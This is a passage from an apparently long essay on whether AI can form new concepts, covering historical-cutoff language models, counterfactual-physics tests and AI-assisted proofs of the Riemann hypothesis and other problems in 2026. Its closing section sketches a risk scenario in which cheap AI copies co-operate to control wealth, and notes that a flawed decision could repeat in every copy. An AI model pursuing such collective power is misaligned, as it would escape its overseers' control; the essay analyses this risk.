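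They are probably right that the model would fail, but nobody alive in 1650 could have done it either. It took people more than two centuries and a great many experiments. No one can run the test as described anyway, because people before Newton did not write nearly enough text to train a modern model.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that researchers can at least attempt. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a language model only on knowledge with a 1911 cut-off, to see whether it would arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张 [Zhang], 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes the proposal and several similar attempts.

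In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026) uses general relativity to argue that language models lack abduction, one of three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If cakes made with weak batter sink and this batter is weak, this cake will sink. Induction finds a rule in many cases, as when a baker sees a hundred cakes made with weak batter sink. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising, such as a cake that sinks although the baker followed the recipe. Zahavy thinks AI is good at induction and quickly mastering deduction, but that language models are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump to a new theory.

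General relativity suits the argument because there was so little data pointing to it. In Newton's theory, a falling body accelerates at

a = (m₁ ÷ m₂) × g

where m₁ is the mass that gravity pulls on, m₂ is the mass that resists being moved, and g is the strength of gravity. All bodies fall equally fast only if the two masses are equal. Newton confirmed that they were to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later did so to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers put down to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A program that looked for patterns in the data would have found Newton's theory in excellent condition.

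However, the equality of the two masses was itself a clue. Newton's theory treats it as a coincidence, while Einstein's explains it, so a program that ranked theories with fewer coincidences higher would have had some reason to look further. The hard part was seeing that a fact everyone had accepted for two centuries still needed explaining. This is again the problem of relevance, which Lenat's heuristics only partly solved for AM.

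### A model that stops at 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, used an even earlier cut-off, training a model called Machina Mirabilis only on text written before 1900. Hla hoped it would come up with quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists 3.29 billion parameters and 22 billion tokens of text. Hla then trained the model further on physics texts and sample answers, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward good physical reasoning about observations that contradicted the physics of the time.

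One of these observations was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light is simply a wave, brighter light should produce faster electrons. In fact their maximum energy depends on the light's colour:

E = h × f − W

Here h is a constant, W is the energy an electron needs to escape, and f is the frequency of the light, which determines its colour. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in separate packets of size h × f.

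When Hla described the effect, Machina Mirabilis once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. According to Zhang, this was close to the idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop it, and most runs failed. The model usually imitated the language of old physics texts without understanding how the phenomena were related. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher. The card does not explain the scale, so the score is mainly useful for comparing versions.

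The answer about pulses is interesting but weak evidence of a new concept. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and physicists discussed the idea for the next two centuries, so old books could have supplied it. What was new in 1905 was the link between energy and colour, and "independent pulses" does not contain that link. A reader who knows the right answer can also pick it out of a pile of wrong ones. If 2% of a model's answers happened to sound right, the chance of at least one among 100 would be

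1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The prompts may also have given away too much. For general relativity, Hla supplied the lift thought experiment, in which a passenger in a closed lift accelerating through empty space feels pressed to the floor, just as if the lift were standing on Earth. Einstein built the theory on the idea that the two situations are equivalent, so a model that receives the lift in its prompt has received a large part of Zahavy's jump. Rewards carry a similar risk, because whoever designs them knows which theory succeeded and can steer a model towards it without showing it any modern text.

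### A model that stops at 1930

Talkie is a larger model with a later cut-off. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes training its 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The paper mentions Hassabis's question, but Talkie could not be a fair test of it, because general relativity was well known by 1930. The paper also mentions targets that would be more suitable, the helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but the first experiments were simpler.

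One experiment measured how surprising the future was to the model. The surprise of a text to which the model gives probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of one in eight means three bits. The researchers took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times* and divided the surprise of each by its length. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This shows how unfamiliar the later world was to the model, but it is little evidence of what the model could invent.

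Another experiment is more relevant to the question of new concepts. The researchers asked models with the 1930 cut-off to solve problems in Python, a modern programming language, although the models had never read about digital computers. Each model saw a few example programs and had 100 tries at each problem. The models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, but they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were single lines or small changes to an example.

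In the best example, the model was given a program that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "cake" becomes "hfpj". Asked to write a program that decodes the word, it changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. If so, the model applied an old idea in a notation it had never seen, which is more than repetition but far from forming a new basic concept.

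Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing, but on text from today's web. This control helps separate the effect of old text from the effect of small size. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and numbers but worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Poor transcription probably explains part of the rest. In controlled tests, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

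Later knowledge can also enter the training data through modern documents that a library has misdated or modern introductions to old books. The researchers filtered out documents with telltale later phrases, but facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws still reached an early version of Talkie, and some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany reached the 13-billion-parameter version. Such a leak would ruin a test of whether a model could arrive at relativity on its own, since a single modern preface to a Victorian physics book might mention curved space.

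Training Talkie to hold a conversation let in more modern influence. The researchers began with period sources such as etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern language model, to judge Talkie's answers. The average rating of those answers rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this process, an earlier version of Talkie wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common on today's websites. If a judge's ratings can unintentionally transfer style, they might also transfer some knowledge of modern physics.

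### Modern models and unfamiliar problems

Researchers can avoid the weaknesses of small historical models by testing a full-size modern one, but that model will have already read about the discoveries it is asked to make. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms and ask language models to solve them. A puzzle about the photoelectric effect, for example, might describe a surface that gives off particles under some kinds of illumination, without mentioning light or electrons.

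Disguising a known discovery as a puzzle makes simple recall harder, but it doesn't remove the solution from the model. Someone who knows the story of Cinderella will recognise it with the names changed, and a model may likewise match the structure of a puzzle to a discovery it has read about. A correct answer could therefore come from either reasoning or recognition. A wrong answer is more informative, because it shows that the model failed even though it had already read about the solution.

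Another approach is to test models in worlds where the known laws of physics are wrong. In July 2026, researchers tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three such worlds. In one, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and the third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics. The models had to infer the laws, state them formally, make predictions and then review their own work. Each stage used a fresh session so that the models could not rely on the earlier conversation.

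| World | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Force equals mass times velocity | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 15 |

The results are not strictly comparable, because runs in the first two worlds also had to meet a requirement about the structure of the reasoning. No runs passed in Decay World, even though the standard there was easier.

In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. An example from the first world shows how this can happen. In that world, a cart pushed from rest with a constant force travels at a constant speed, so pushing it for twice as long moves it twice as far. Under Newton's laws, it would go four times as far. A model that answers "four times" is right that the cart goes farther but wrong about how much farther.

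The models were also poor at catching such slips. When a run contained an earlier error, the model's own review reported no error at least two-thirds of the time. The scoring had problems too, because AI judges that were reliable in one world were not necessarily reliable in another.

This test requires a model to hold on to a new relation between familiar concepts: force, mass and velocity. That should be easier than forming a new basic concept. Einstein had to do the same when he gave up the idea that time passes at the same rate for everyone. The results suggest that training on a lot of text can make a wrong theory hard to abandon. People have the same trouble. Students who have learned Newton's laws often go back to assuming that a moving object needs a constant push. The failures are therefore evidence of a difficulty in three models, all of which have successors, rather than of a barrier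 that separates machines from people.

### What failure and success would mean

Machina Mirabilis failed, but so would almost any model of its size. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

6 × parameters × tokens

which gives the following figures, with OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020 for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ |
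| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ |

By this estimate, GPT-3 used about 700 times as much computing as Machina Mirabilis, and nobody would expect GPT-3 to make a major discovery in physics even with modern textbooks. Machina Mirabilis can also process only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, whereas Einstein worked on general relativity for about seven years. It would probably have failed whether or not the abstraction barrier exists.

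A better experiment would be to give the model the missing idea and test whether it can use it. If the model could not work out the photoelectric equation even after reading that light comes in packets, the problem would be its general ability. If it could use the idea easily but never proposed it in thousands of attempts, the case for a barrier to forming new concepts would be stronger. Even then, the failure would not prove that the model cannot form them. The same reasoning would imply that almost no physicist of 1911 could, since almost all of them had access to the same literature as Einstein and did not find general relativity.

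Larger historical models should help. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But the supply is limited, and an earlier cut-off leaves less of it, so researchers may have to get more out of the same text or let the model learn from experiments as well. In May 2026, researchers proposed a stricter version of the test, in which experts would act as the machine's assistants and give it the result of any experiment that was possible by the cut-off date.

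Success would also be hard to interpret, because many of the ingredients of general relativity were in print by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and the idea behind his lift thought experiment in 1907. Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into one geometry, and mathematicians had developed the tools for describing curved spaces. Zahavy recounts that even before special relativity, Henri Poincaré had used the same transformed time that Einstein later used, but regarded it as fictitious. A model that put these pieces together would have done something extraordinary, but someone who believes in the barrier could still call it recombination.

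If general relativity only recombined existing ideas, as that defence holds, then recombination is enough for one of the greatest discoveries in physics, and a machine limited to it could go as far as Einstein did. If general relativity did require a new basic concept, then a model that found the theory without leaked knowledge would refute the claim that there is a barrier. Those who believe in the barrier should decide which view of general relativity they hold before anyone runs the test.

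A numerical answer also makes the result easier to judge. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, an arcsecond being 1/3,600 of a degree. His finished theory, general relativity, gives about 1.7. A model that repeated the literature of 1911 would answer 0.83, while one that had worked out general relativity, or had been trained on a later document that leaked into its training text, would answer about 1.7. Researchers could then ask for the derivation and check the training text for leaks, which is much more reliable than deciding whether "independent pulses" sounds like quantum theory.

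Experiments with raw data avoid the problem of old books altogether. Zhang describes one by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who gave an AI model data from many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's laws. Newton needed one rule for every pair of bodies:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The model learned something about the orbits, but instead of this rule it arrived at a different wrong law of gravity for each system.

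This is the most direct evidence for the weak claim, because the model had the data and still did not form the concept that makes sense of them. But it concerns only one model, and finding a single law would do little to improve a model's orbit predictions if several bad laws already predict well enough. Mullainathan suggests judging AI theories by how simple they are and how much they explain, as well as by how accurately they predict. If a model trained in that way found Newton's law, the barrier would look like a fault in the training. If many such attempts failed, even with large models and plenty of data, that would be much stronger evidence of a barrier than the failures so far.

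Mathematics should be an easier place to look for new concepts, since a system can test them without a telescope or laboratory. Mullainathan already sees some small new abstractions in an AI's May 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, although that system, too, drew on ideas from the human literature.

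## What the AI proofs of famous problems in 2026 show

AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026, including the Erdős conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, settled the Jacobian conjecture in July. Fortune (2026) described AI as "reaching places where the human mind can't follow". If that were literally true, the proofs would be the best evidence so far of a structural difference. Mathematicians can check by identifying which ideas in a proof were already in print and trying to learn the rest.

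### More pairs of points than Erdős expected

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2n. A grid with lines a fifth of a unit apart gives about 6n, because each point away from the edge has 12 partners one unit away. Four of these are five squares away along a grid line, and the other eight are three squares away along one axis and four along the other, since 3² + 4² = 5².

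Still finer grids give each point more partners, but the gain is small compared with the number of extra points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs among n points stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May, an OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arrangements of as many points as one likes with at least n^(1+δ) pairs.

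The construction keeps the idea of a grid but changes the numbers behind it:

1. **Points as numbers.** The point a squares across and b squares up stands for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1.
2. **Steps as products.** Among these numbers 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Steps of length 5 come from multiplying two of its factors: (2 + i)² is 3 + 4i, (2 + i)(2 − i) is 5, and (2 − i)² is 3 − 4i. Quarter turns give four versions of each, which makes the 12 partners.
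3. **The cost of more choices.** Primes such as 13 and 17 split in the same way. A grid built from 5 and 13 gives each point 16 partners and has 65 points per unit square. Adding 17 doubles the partners to 32 but multiplies the points by 17, to 1,105. The next primes are larger, so the exchange keeps getting worse.
4. **A larger number system.** Some number systems have 2d dimensions instead of two, and in them a single prime can split into d pairs of factors. Picking one factor from each pair gives 2^d combinations without bringing in a larger prime.
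5. **Back to the plane.** There are d ways to draw the numbers of such a system as points in a plane. The construction keeps the numbers that lie within a fixed distance of the centre in all d drawings, then uses one of the drawings. The steps have length 1 in every drawing, so enough of them lead from one kept point to another.

Each increase in d now multiplies the partners by about A and the points by about B. With B^d points and A^d partners for each, the number of partners is n^δ, where

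δ = log A ÷ log B

If A were 2 and B were 1,000, δ would be about 0.1. Some combinations of factors give no usable step, so the construction must start with enough choices to keep A above 1.

It also needs B to stay bounded as d grows, which fails in most families of number systems. But in 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved that certain sequences of number systems, called class field towers, never end, and B stays bounded in these.

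The grid and the towers had therefore both been in the literature for more than 60 years, and the new step was using the towers on a question about distances. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, observed that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he also thought that no human should get credit for the solution. Both remarks seem right. A number theorist can follow every step, so the counterexample is no evidence of concepts beyond human understanding, but for decades nobody had put its parts together. Like the explanation for the bakery's sinking cakes, it combined subjects that people usually consider separately.

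### Fluids that break down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can break down in finite time. On 3 September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that AI might solve it in an unhelpful way. The answer would make little difference to weather forecasting, where people already know how well their simulations work. Mathematicians mainly wanted the methods a solution would bring, and a mostly AI-generated solution might come in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

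Five days later, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution, in which a flow does break down. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted results with Alpöge hours earlier. They proved that several fluid equations allow a breakdown when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. These included the Euler equations, which leave out internal friction.

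Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily, but Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that the strategy came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The strategy begins with a large flow and adds a small, fine ripple in one place. The large flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple takes over, and then a still finer ripple grows on top of that one. Each ripple has almost no effect on the larger flow, which keeps each stage under control. Infinitely many stages can fit into a finite time if they get shorter quickly enough. Stages of 1 second, ½ a second, ¼ of a second and so on, for example, add up to 2 seconds.

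Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had achieved a similar result, but only with an outside force that was not completely smooth. Buckmaster explained the main ideas of the improvement to Tao (2026) over the phone, so human experts can clearly understand them. But he and Alpöge had first spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form.

OpenAI's solution came with a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that the two do not correspond. A Lean check can therefore establish a theorem without supporting the written proof. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. Williams (2026) describes this as a stronger result than OpenAI's in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous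 problem*.

Buckmaster had called September's events "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. The comparison leaves out Tao's worry, because a chess program only has to win, while mathematicians expect a proof to give them ideas for the next problem.

### Hundreds of results in a day

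According to Konstantin Kakaes at Quanta Magazine, OpenAI released 377 results on 6 October, most of them from a single prompt. For those results, people gave almost no guidance after choosing the problem. That choice still matters because it supplies the sense of what is interesting, which Lenat had to write into AM by hand.

OpenAI had announced ten results on 1 August and announced three more on 26 October. Quanta Magazine notes that the papers from all three dates name only "OpenAI" as their author. A spokesperson attributed one of the papers to everyone at the company, so the author lists do not show who chose the problems.

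### The road to the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum converges only when the real part of s is above 1, but mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers in a standard way. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, those other points all have a real part of exactly ½, so they lie on one line, called the critical line.

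These zeros determine how much the number of primes differs from the usual estimate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by only about 38,000. A zero with real part β allows errors of roughly x^β in the count up to x. If every β is ½, the errors never grow much faster than √x.

During the summer, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to attack the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed, but according to Anthropic it produced a partial result as an unintended byproduct. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* proves that at least two thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line, in the limit of larger and larger zeros. Hugh Montgomery had already obtained the same fraction for a related question by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's paper used the same facts about primes without that assumption.

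In October, OpenAI published a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which all the zeros lie at least some fixed distance to the left of the line where the real part is 1. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts soon worked through the proof, and one called its implications "staggering". That month, Tao responded to related work with a challenge that aimed to use AI to improve human understanding of mathematics instead of replacing it (Tao, *An experimental AI-math challenge*, 2026).

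On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation to a larger family of functions. The timeline he published with it covers 41 days, from one of OpenAI's new results on 6 October to 16 November. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that forecasters had recently expected a proof in about 2035, and quotes Yudkowsky, who took the result as a danger sign.

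This proof needed far more human guidance than OpenAI's bulk release. Kakaes describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. Alpöge says he chose two quite different ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude did much of the work from there, using some mathematics outside Alpöge's expertise.

### What the computer checks established

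Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any such release: whether the formal statement matches the real one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not some other, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) settled all four within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted every step. Two of them come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland's *Verification files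 for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also found that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The hypothesis is therefore true. But as Torres points out, the checks do not explain the proof. A checker confirms each step without understanding the overall argument, much as the person with the pencil worked through the language model's trillion operations without knowing what they were for. Alpöge's short outline did not help most readers either, and one expert told Quanta Magazine, "It reads like it was written by an insane person."

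### How the argument works

An online guide to the code, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three parts:

1. **A ceiling.** The proof builds a measure of how far the primes up to x stray from what one would expect. It shows that over certain long stretches of numbers, the measure never rises above x^(½ + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. There are such stretches as far out as one cares to look.
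2. **A contradiction.** A zero to the right of the critical line would push the measure through the ceiling. If its real part were 0.6, it would cause swings of about x^0.6, which is 10¹² when x is 10²⁰. With ε at 0.001, the ceiling is only about 1.5 × 10¹⁰. So there can be no such zero.
3. **A reflection.** Zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side. Since there are none on the right, there are none on the left.

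Mathematicians understand the second and third parts well. The difficulty is in the ceiling, and so is the new idea.

The idea comes from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed in the 1960s to count the solutions of equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting a repeated zero as many times as it repeats. If someone can build a polynomial of degree D in which every solution is a zero repeated M times, there are at most D ÷ M solutions, so for a given degree, more repetition gives a lower limit. With degree 1,000 and 50 repetitions, for example, there are at most 20 solutions.

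Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but nobody knows how to take the derivative of a whole number. Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts instead, an established technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift takes the place of one repetition. Claude suggested chaining about √x lifts, a line that Alpöge thought would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". When x is a trillion, the chain has a million lifts.

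A person can reason about a chain of a million lifts without holding each link in mind separately, if one rule describes every link. People already reason about endless chains this way when they use induction. It is harder to know enough about both Stepanov's method and theta lifts to suspect that one could replace the other.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Five days after the proof's release, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in two much shorter versions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shortest passed every check and proves exactly the same theorems. The length of the original therefore may not show that the proof is beyond people, although it looks like the clearest sign of this.

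The table shows how long a person would need to read each version at five seconds a line, without sleep. It also includes Anthropic's recent Lean version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, which is 13 million lines long, according to SiliconANGLE.

| Lean proof | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, original | 17 million | 2.7 years |
| Fermat's last theorem | 13 million | 2.1 years |
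| Riemann hypothesis, readable version | 300,000 | 17 days |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact version | 76,000 | 4.4 days |

People can understand a proof that takes millions of lines of Lean, as number theorists have understood Wiles's proof since the 1990s. Lean code is long because it must include every small step and any theory missing from Lean's library. In the Chinese news article *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, Jay (2026) reports that the final argument for the Riemann hypothesis takes up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

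Volunteers had tried to shorten the original by deleting code that the final theorem never used, but this could remove only about 8%. A rewrite could drop more than 99% of the code because most of it was needed only for the original's roundabout way of proving the theorem.

Alpöge first said that a written version of the proof would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that the true figure was about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". If pages shrank in proportion to code, the compact version would be fewer than 300 pages, though code that dense might need more explanation per line.

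### Proofs without readers

A proof can be short without anyone understanding it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the three results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. The Euler result came first, with a proof that people could read. The Navier–Stokes result came second, with a readable but incomplete account, and the Riemann result came last, with a proof that existed only in Lean.

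Mathematicians began working to understand the proof at once. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had a 265-page draft guide ready within two days, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the ceiling but does not prove the ceiling, which it reduces to thirteen unproved hypotheses. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which appeared on 2 December, gives a shorter derivation that also leaves out the key arithmetic bound. Neither account proves the part that contains the new idea. Jack Thorne lectured on the proof to a packed theatre in Cambridge on 1 December (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

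Some mathematicians doubt that proofs nobody can read are of much use, because they want a proof to teach them something. Others are adapting their institutions to such proofs. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, asks contributors to disclose how much of a paper AI wrote and how much of it they understand.

Human proofs can also be too hard for most readers to check. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems in it. Few people could have judged either proof by reading it through, but the proof Alpöge released was correct despite being unreadable, while Masullo's readable draft was wrong. Mathematicians used to get both certainty and understanding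 from reading a proof, but AI now provides certainty much faster than understanding.

### New concepts, wide connections or a long detour

The Riemann proof might contain concepts that people did not have, connect known ideas across more fields than any one person knows well, or be the result of a long search that left much unnecessary material in the proof.

The best candidate for a new concept is the chain of lifts. Number theorists had long wanted something that would do for whole numbers what repeated zeros do for polynomials, and they may come to treat the chain as a basic, named tool. But all its parts are familiar, and Alpöge could describe it to other mathematicians in a few lines. It seems closer to the concepts grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, which combined familiar elements in unfamiliar ways, than to a concept people cannot form. If the abstraction barrier exists, this proof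 does not clearly cross it.

There is more evidence for wide connections. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The ceiling alone requires theta lifts, Iwasawa theory and Galois representations, which encode the symmetries of equations. Few people know all of these well. Alpöge did not, although he had prepared for the problem since his student days. The unit distance counterexample fits the same pattern on a smaller scale.

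Such breadth could still come from speed. A person who lived for several centuries could study each field in turn, and a team of specialists could divide the fields. The difference would be structural only if seeing the connection required holding several fields in mind at once, as with Halford's five-way interactions. The link between repeated zeros and theta lifts involves only two things, so a person might have seen it after learning enough about both. Completing the ceiling may have depended on many more, but nobody yet understands that part well enough to tell.

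The third reading is right about the text, since a version less than a hundredth as long proves the same theorems. It is less convincing about how the proof was found, because good judgement followed by careless writing can also produce an untidy proof, and Alpöge was in a hurry. The suggestion to use √x lifts also does not look like the product of blind search, because there was nothing much shorter or simpler to vary. But a published proof omits the failed attempts, and if Claude made millions of them, what looks like insight could be partly the result of making a very large number of guesses.

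The best test of this would be for Anthropic to release the record of the work. If most attempts went in roughly the right direction, the system had good judgement. If successes were scattered among vast numbers of unrelated failures, speed would explain more of the result. Another test would be to give new models the same problem, without Alpöge's hints or any text about his proof, and limit how many attempts they could make.

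To look for new concepts, mathematicians could list every definition in the compact version that has no counterpart in the literature. They could start with Rubinstein's guide, which surveys the published results that the original uses. Then they could write each new definition out in older terms and measure how much longer the proof becomes, as Barkeshli and colleagues suggest for abstractions in general. A definition that saves thousands of lines in this proof and also shortens proofs of unrelated theorems could reasonably be called a new concept.

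The proof also offers a way to test whether people can acquire the idea behind it. Alpöge expects the method to extend to a still more general statement, the extended Riemann hypothesis. Specialists could study the chain of lifts for as long as they liked and then try to prove the extension without AI. Success would show that they had acquired the idea. They would have checked the proof without understanding it if they could follow every line but not use its method on anything new.

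## Differences already present in AI systems, and what they mean for catastrophic risk

AI systems already differ from people in ways that have little to do with speed. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power. Two of them, faster input and output and faster internal processing, are forms of speed. The other four are exact copying, shared learning, a very large working memory and the ability to move between machines. Without copying and shared learning, a human mind running 10,000 times faster would still be a single mind that had to learn everything for itself.

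Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) contains an earlier, similar list that also covers uploads, which are hypothetical human minds transferred to software. An upload would think like a person and still be easy to copy, so a mind must be digital to have this advantage but doesn't have to think in an alien way.

### Copies with the same memories

A language model's state consists of its parameters and the text of its current session, so copying both creates a second system that continues from the same point. If a model has spent a week going through a bakery's accounts, a thousand copies can start work without repeating that week. Sotala points out that a person needs two or three decades to become productive, and that raising a child to 18 in the United States cost more than $200,000.

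AI companies already run many copies of the same model at once, so the systems of 2026 have this advantage almost in full. The main limit is the cost of hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would in ten years cost

10⁹ ÷ 4¹⁰ ≈ $950

Sotala draws on the economist Robin Hanson to argue that cheap copying could push wages down towards the cost of a copy's hardware, because making another copy is profitable as long as it earns more than that. Each copy would be poor, but together the copies would control a lot of wealth, which they could use if they co-operated.

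Large groups of people find co-operation hard even when they all want the same thing. Suppose 100 bakeries would benefit equally from a better road, and every $100 spent on it brings $200 in total benefits. A bakery that pays $100 gets back only $2, so each one hopes the others will pay. Copies of a mind that shared a goal would not have this problem, because it would make no difference to them which one paid. But identical minds do not always share a goal. Copies of a mind that wanted money for itself would be rivals, and Sotala accepts that uploads might co-operate no better than people do.

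Copying an AI system also copies its flaws. An adversary that can exploit a weakness in one copy of the Go program KataGo can exploit it in every copy, and an AI system that made a bad decision about a power grid could make it everywhere at once. On the other hand, overseers can test a saved copy in thousands of situations and go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong, which they can't do with a human employee.

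### Learning once for every copy

During training, many copies of a model work on different examples. Each copy calculates how the parameters should change to reduce its errors, and every copy then applies the average of these changes. If three copies calculate changes of +0.04, +0.01 and −0.02 for one parameter, all three raise it by 0.01. Each copy therefore also learns from examples that only other copies processed. A baker who can tell by touch when dough is ready can't transfer that skill directly to apprentices, so each of them has to learn it by handling a lot of dough.

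The systems of 2026 share learning this way during training but mostly not afterwards. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once people start using it, so a lesson from one session reaches the others only if someone stores it as text or uses it in later training. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning as a practical weakness of today's models.

They also note that a system may not be able to learn to make decisions from another agent's recorded experience alone. Suppose a baker takes cakes out early whenever the oven smells too hot. The recordings show early removal and good cakes, but not the smell. A system that learned from the recordings might conclude that less baking makes better cakes. To discover its mistake, it would need to try leaving some cakes in longer.

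Sotala imagined something more flexible than copying whole models, in which one mind masters a skill and passes it to others as a self-contained module. This depends on skills being separable, but training spreads a skill across many parameters that also serve other purposes. Moving a skill between different models is therefore much harder than copying the whole model.

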